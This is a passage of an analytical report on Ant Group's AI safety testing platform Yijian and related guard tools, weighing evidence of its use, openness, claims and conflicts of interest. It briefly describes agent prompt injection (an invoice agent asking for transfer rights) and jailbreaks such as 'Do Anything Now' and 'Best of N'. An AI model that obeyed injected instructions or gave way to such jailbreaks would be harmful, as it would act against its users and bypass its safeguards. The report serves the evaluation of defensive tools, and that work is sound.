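For agents already in use, Ant's subsidiary sells a plug-in called 蚁天鉴龙虾卫士 ("Yitianjian Lobster Guard"), named after the nickname for OpenClaw agents. According to ITBear, it monitors an agent's running environment for abnormal tool calls, requests for unauthorized access, and injected malicious instructions. If an agent assigned to summarize invoices asked for permission to make transfers, the plug-in should detect the request. ITBear does not specify whether the plug-in can stop an action before it happens, which is crucial for payments because an alert is of limited use once the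 money has gone. The article also gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

### Yijian's status in late 2026

In August 2026, Ant Digital Technologies (蚂蚁数科), Ant Group's digital technology subsidiary, was selling Yitianjian. It had also entered the market for agents. In June 2025, it announced that it would develop more than 100 agent products for finance with industry partners (Ant Digital Technologies, 2025), so it could offer a bank both an agent and the means of checking it.

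It is unclear whether Yijian survives as a separate name or service. The 2024 summary of the white paper on model assessment still distinguishes the testing platform from Tianjian. ITBear's August 2026 article names only the suite and the plug-in, though it lists evaluation as the first stage of the cycle. Ant's newer work, including Agent3σ and the open-source guardrail it released in July 2026, has other names. The most likely explanation is that Ant absorbed Yijian's tests into the suite and stopped promoting the name, but no announcement confirms this or establishes whether developers can still use the free tools from 2023.

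## Users, public access and independent evidence

Ant named no outside user of Yijian when it launched the platform in 2022 or relaunched it in 2023. Wang Weiqiang called the suite publicly available in his December speech, but AntTech mentions no customers in its summary of the speech.

Ant itself is the most likely user. According to AntTech, Ant had organized the robustness problems of several lines of business into one system, so it probably tested its own fraud models. But AntTech doesn't identify any model that Ant tested or any fault that it found. Ant has been more specific about its newer work on agent security. In July 2026, it named two of its products that already used this work, the payment service Alipay AI Pay and the health app AQ, but it did not mention Yijian.

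Two other statements do not establish that anyone uses Yijian. The five sectors in the 2023 announcement, from finance to e-commerce, are ones that the tools "can serve" (可服务于), in Huanqiu's wording. ITBear reports, in a 2026 sentence that also praises Ant Digital Technologies' AI security products, that the company serves all of China's state-owned and joint-stock banks and more than 60% of its local commercial banks. These figures cover customers of the whole company, which also sells agents for finance and launched a storage engine for blockchains in 2022, so the 60% would include a local bank that bought only the storage engine.

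Yijian may still have had many users. Developers could try free tools without a publicly announced contract, and a bank has good reason not to publicize that it is checking its fraud model for faults. Ant could have published totals, such as the number of models tested, without identifying users, but its launch announcements contain none.

### Free to use, but probably never open source

Software is open source if its authors publish the code under a licence that lets others read, run and change it. According to one summary of an Ant post, Yijian is open source. AntTech credits Ant with "open-sourcing platforms such as" Yijian and YinYu, a framework for computing on private data.

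The other accounts suggest that Yijian was not open source. In its 2022 press release, Ant Group applied the term "open source" to YinYu's framework and to the graph database TuGraph, whose code it put on GitHub, but wrote only that Yijian "offers robustness evaluation". In its conference summary, AntTech likewise used "free robustness testing" for Yijian and "open-source" for TuGraph. In 2023, Ant declared Yijian 2.0 "fully open" (全面开放), but developers reached it through an API. Neither launch announcement directs readers to a code repository, a test set or a technical paper for Yijian.

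The most likely explanation is an error in the machine summary. The Chinese words for "open" (开放) and "open source" (开源) differ by one character, and YinYu, mentioned in the same sentence, was open source. Ant Group's GitHub profile lists TuGraph and five security projects, including YinYu under its English name, SecretFlow, but it does not list Yijian. The list is incomplete, since Ant refers readers to another site for more projects, but it would be odd to omit a flagship testing platform.

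With the code, an outsider could check a result by seeing which attacks the platform runs and repeating the same test a year later. A developer who uses the API receives a report and has to trust that Ant hasn't changed the questions since the last report. The developer must also let Ant's software send the model many questions. A bank may not want another company to collect its fraud model's answers, because they could help somebody train a copy. An advantage of keeping the questions private is that developers can't train their models to pass them.

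### Ant's claims about the platform

Ant called Yijian an industry first in both 2022 and 2023, but changed the wording. In 2022 Ant described it as the first "industrial-grade" platform for all types of data. In 2023, according to Huanqiu, the claim was that it was the first such platform to be used in industry. AntTech's summary of Ant's research has a third version, the first industrial-grade platform for "trustworthy AI", which is a wider subject than security. The 2023 claim should be the easiest to support, because Ant needed to name only one industrial user.

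Claims to be first are common in this field. In September 2026, a public testing centre in Shanghai launched what the city's authorities called the country's first public service platform for testing the safety of generative AI. Ant had offered free tests of generative models three years earlier. Shanghai's claim and Ant's can both be true if "public service" means that a public body runs the platform. Even if nobody disputed that Yijian came first, a later platform might find more faults.

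The figure of more than 1,000 patents also appears in both years. AntTech described them as "AI-related" in its review of 2022, while Huanqiu described them in 2023 as patents on trustworthy AI. The figure probably refers to Ant's general portfolio and not to inventions made for Yijian, since it stayed the same after the platform gained two new tools. Ant did not list the patent numbers in either year. Such a list would have let outsiders read how some of the tests worked, because patent offices publish the method behind each patent.

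Huanqiu also reported that the 2023 conference selected Yijian 2.0 as one of its showpieces, or 镇馆之宝 ("treasures of the exhibition hall"). The previous year's conference had eight of these, including YinYu, according to AntTech. Selection is a sign that the organizers found a product interesting, but neither account gives the criteria. Finding out whether a testing tool works would require running it on a model whose faults are already known, and exhibition judges rarely have time to do that.

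A failure rate, or a measured improvement after a repair, would be better evidence than any of these. Ant came closest in Wang Weiqiang's speech. AntTech reports that Ant's screening of training data "significantly" reduced the rate of risky output compared with the untreated model, but it gives no numbers, and the improvement came from the screening, not from Yijian.

Other Chinese testers do publish numbers that readers can examine and dispute. The science and technology tests of July 2026, which found that disguised attacks succeeded about half the time, also produced a ranking of all 38 models. China Science Daily reported that 21 of them refused fewer than half of the requests that combined an invented scenario with examples. The testers checked the answers against 94,108 scientific documents and 34,452 encyclopedia entries, because an accurate answer to a malicious request is more dangerous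 than a wrong one. Of the answers the models gave, 55.1% were both easy to misuse and fairly reliable by the testers' definition.

### Outside assessments

The most favourable outside judgement comes from the market research company IDC, which placed Ant Digital Technologies among the leaders in its 2026 assessment of Chinese platforms for evaluating the safety of generative AI, according to ITBear. IDC cited the company's technical experience, the maturity of its product and its large-scale use in finance, healthcare and manufacturing. If IDC confirmed this use with customers, it has better evidence of it than Ant's launch announcements provide. But ITBear's article is unsigned, gives its source only as "the internet", and doesn't name any customers or other leaders or give the scoring criteria. Analysts usually base such rankings on interviews with vendors and their clients, so a high place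 suggests a successful business but doesn't establish that the tests catch most unsafe answers.

Ant's competitors also publicize their inclusion in IDC reports. NSFOCUS (2026), a security company, announced that IDC had selected it for a similar report in October 2025, and attributed this to its strength in six areas, including model, data and content security. Readers can't learn from such announcements which companies IDC left out or why.

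In October 2026 IDC judged that AI security technology was not yet mature, according to *机构：到2030年中国AI安全市场规模将达340亿元* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news outlet 财闻. IDC expects the Chinese AI security market to reach 34 billion yuan by 2030 after growing by more than 50% a year for five years. That implies a starting size of less than about 4.5 billion yuan (34 / 1.5^5), so Ant is a leader in a small, young market. *创新洞察:中国AI安全测试* (2026), a research note from the analyst firm Gartner, advises Chinese companies that build their own AI applications to add adversarial tests to their usual security testing. This supports the case for products like Yijian, but the published abstract does not evaluate any of them.

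News coverage adds little independent evidence. Help Net Security's *Ant Group supports industrial collaborations in the digital economy* repeats whole sentences from the 2022 press release but omits "industrial-grade" from the description of the platform.

Ant's launch partners, CAICT and Tsinghua, are better qualified to judge, but they are not independent. In 2023, CAICT and Ant also helped found an initiative on trustworthy generative AI. The partners' involvement makes it likely that someone outside Ant examined the platform's design, but Ant did not explain how the three divided the work or whether CAICT ever measured how often the platform was wrong.

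CAICT, which helped launch Yijian in 2022, has had its own safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI, an English-language newsletter about Chinese AI, reviewed three Chinese safety evaluations in 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes CAICT's benchmark as having been "the clear standout in terms of regular updates" in that review. It was the only one of the three that seemed to be updated regularly, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. This praise does not extend to Yijian.

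### Selling both the test and the remedy

Ant sells the filter as well as the test, which gives it a reason to want bad results before a sale and good ones afterwards. This could affect the results even if nobody at Ant cheated. In the earlier example, an imperfect judge reported a failure rate of 4.7% when the true rate was 2%. A company that sold only tests would be embarrassed by that error and want to correct it, but one that also sells filters has less reason to, because the error makes the filter look more than twice as necessary.

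There are still good reasons for one company to both test a model and supply its filter. The people who run a filter see new attacks as they happen and can add them to the test the same day, while an outside tester might not hear of them for months. The developer has to give only one company access to its model and its failures. If an unsafe answer gets through, the tester and the filter's supplier can't blame each other. Ant also has long experience of fighting fraud, and its staff who know how criminals probe a payment system can help with both jobs. Computer security has similar arrangements, with many companies that look for weaknesses in a client's network also selling products to protect it.

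A buyer can keep most of these benefits and still limit the conflict of interest. For example, a bank could use Ant's test to find faults and Ant's filter to block them, then have someone else run the final test before release, with questions Ant has never seen. This costs more, but the bank needs the second tester only when deciding whether to release the model.

### Tools that outsiders can inspect

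The closest open counterpart to Yijian is A.I.G, from the Chinese internet company Tencent. *Time for an AI Health Check?* (Tencent, 2025) presents it as an open-source red-teaming platform that checks for three leading risks "in one click". Ant made a similar promise in 2022, of testing with a "single click". Unlike with Yijian, anyone can look up what Tencent's tool does, because its code and documentation are public, as shown in *A.I.G*, Tencent's introduction to the code.

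Tencent's post also shows why an open tool is useful. It lists well-known jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, for each year from 2023 to 2025. In "Do Anything Now" (2023), the user asks the model to play a character without rules. In "Best of N" (2024), the user tries many variations of a request until one works. Users of an open tool can check whether it includes last year's attacks and add any that are missing, while users of Yijian would have to ask Ant.

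Ant itself has become more open. Its SingGuard-NSFA, released in July 2026, checks an agent's requests and responses for attacks before the agent acts. Ant published the code and the models. As a guard, SingGuard-NSFA resembles Tianjian more than Yijian, but Ant described its tests in far more detail than Yijian's. They cover 185 attack scenarios and 133 languages with nearly 100,000 samples. From these figures, readers can work out that each scenario would have about four samples in each language if Ant spread them evenly, far too few to show that the guard can recognize a particular attack in, for example, Vietnamese. The smallest of the four models, with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), matched competitors ten times its size in Ant's evaluation.

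In September 2026 the same laboratory released SingProbe, which reads internal signals that a language model already produces while writing an answer. It turns them into running scores for the user's intent, the safety of the answer and the risk that the model is making things up, so an application can stop an answer partway through (财经网, *蚂蚁开源大模型安全护栏SingProbe，已适配29个主流开源模型*, 2026). Ant published the code, the models and a benchmark called SingStreamBench, which measures whether a guard raises the alarm at all and whether it does so too early or too late. According to 智东西, SingProbe added less than 0.5% to the work of generating text in one of Ant's production systems. It beat the public tools Ant chose for comparison at detecting unsafe answers and roughly equalled them at detecting invented facts.

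Ant has reported a kind of result for SingProbe that Yijian lacks. A medical version corrected 25.03% of the answers that a medical model had originally got wrong. If the model made 200 mistakes in 1,000 answers, about 50 would now be right. The figure doesn't include the effect on the 800 answers that were already right. If the corrections made 5% of those wrong, 40 right answers would be lost and the net gain would be only about ten. Ant's own team produced all these results, but other researchers can now run the published models and look for such side effects.

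Shanghai's information security testing centre launched a public service for testing the safety of generative AI on 14 September 2026, mainly to help smaller companies meet safety rules. It does not offer the service's code. The service tests models for illegal content, discrimination and factual errors, and its operators say it is at least 95% accurate in judging a model's violations, according to 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026), a notice from the city's economic commission.

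The notice does not define accuracy, and what the 95% figure shows depends heavily on the definition. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are unsafe. If 95% is the share of all answers that the judge marks correctly, it may make 500 mistakes, and a useless judge that passed every answer would score 98%. If it is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, the judge finds at least 190 of the 200 but might also flag thousands of safe ones. If it is the share of flagged answers that are unsafe, there will be few false alarms, but the judge could miss most of the 200. A company that uses the service can at least ask the centre which definition it uses, and can test the claim by having people mark a sample of the same answers.
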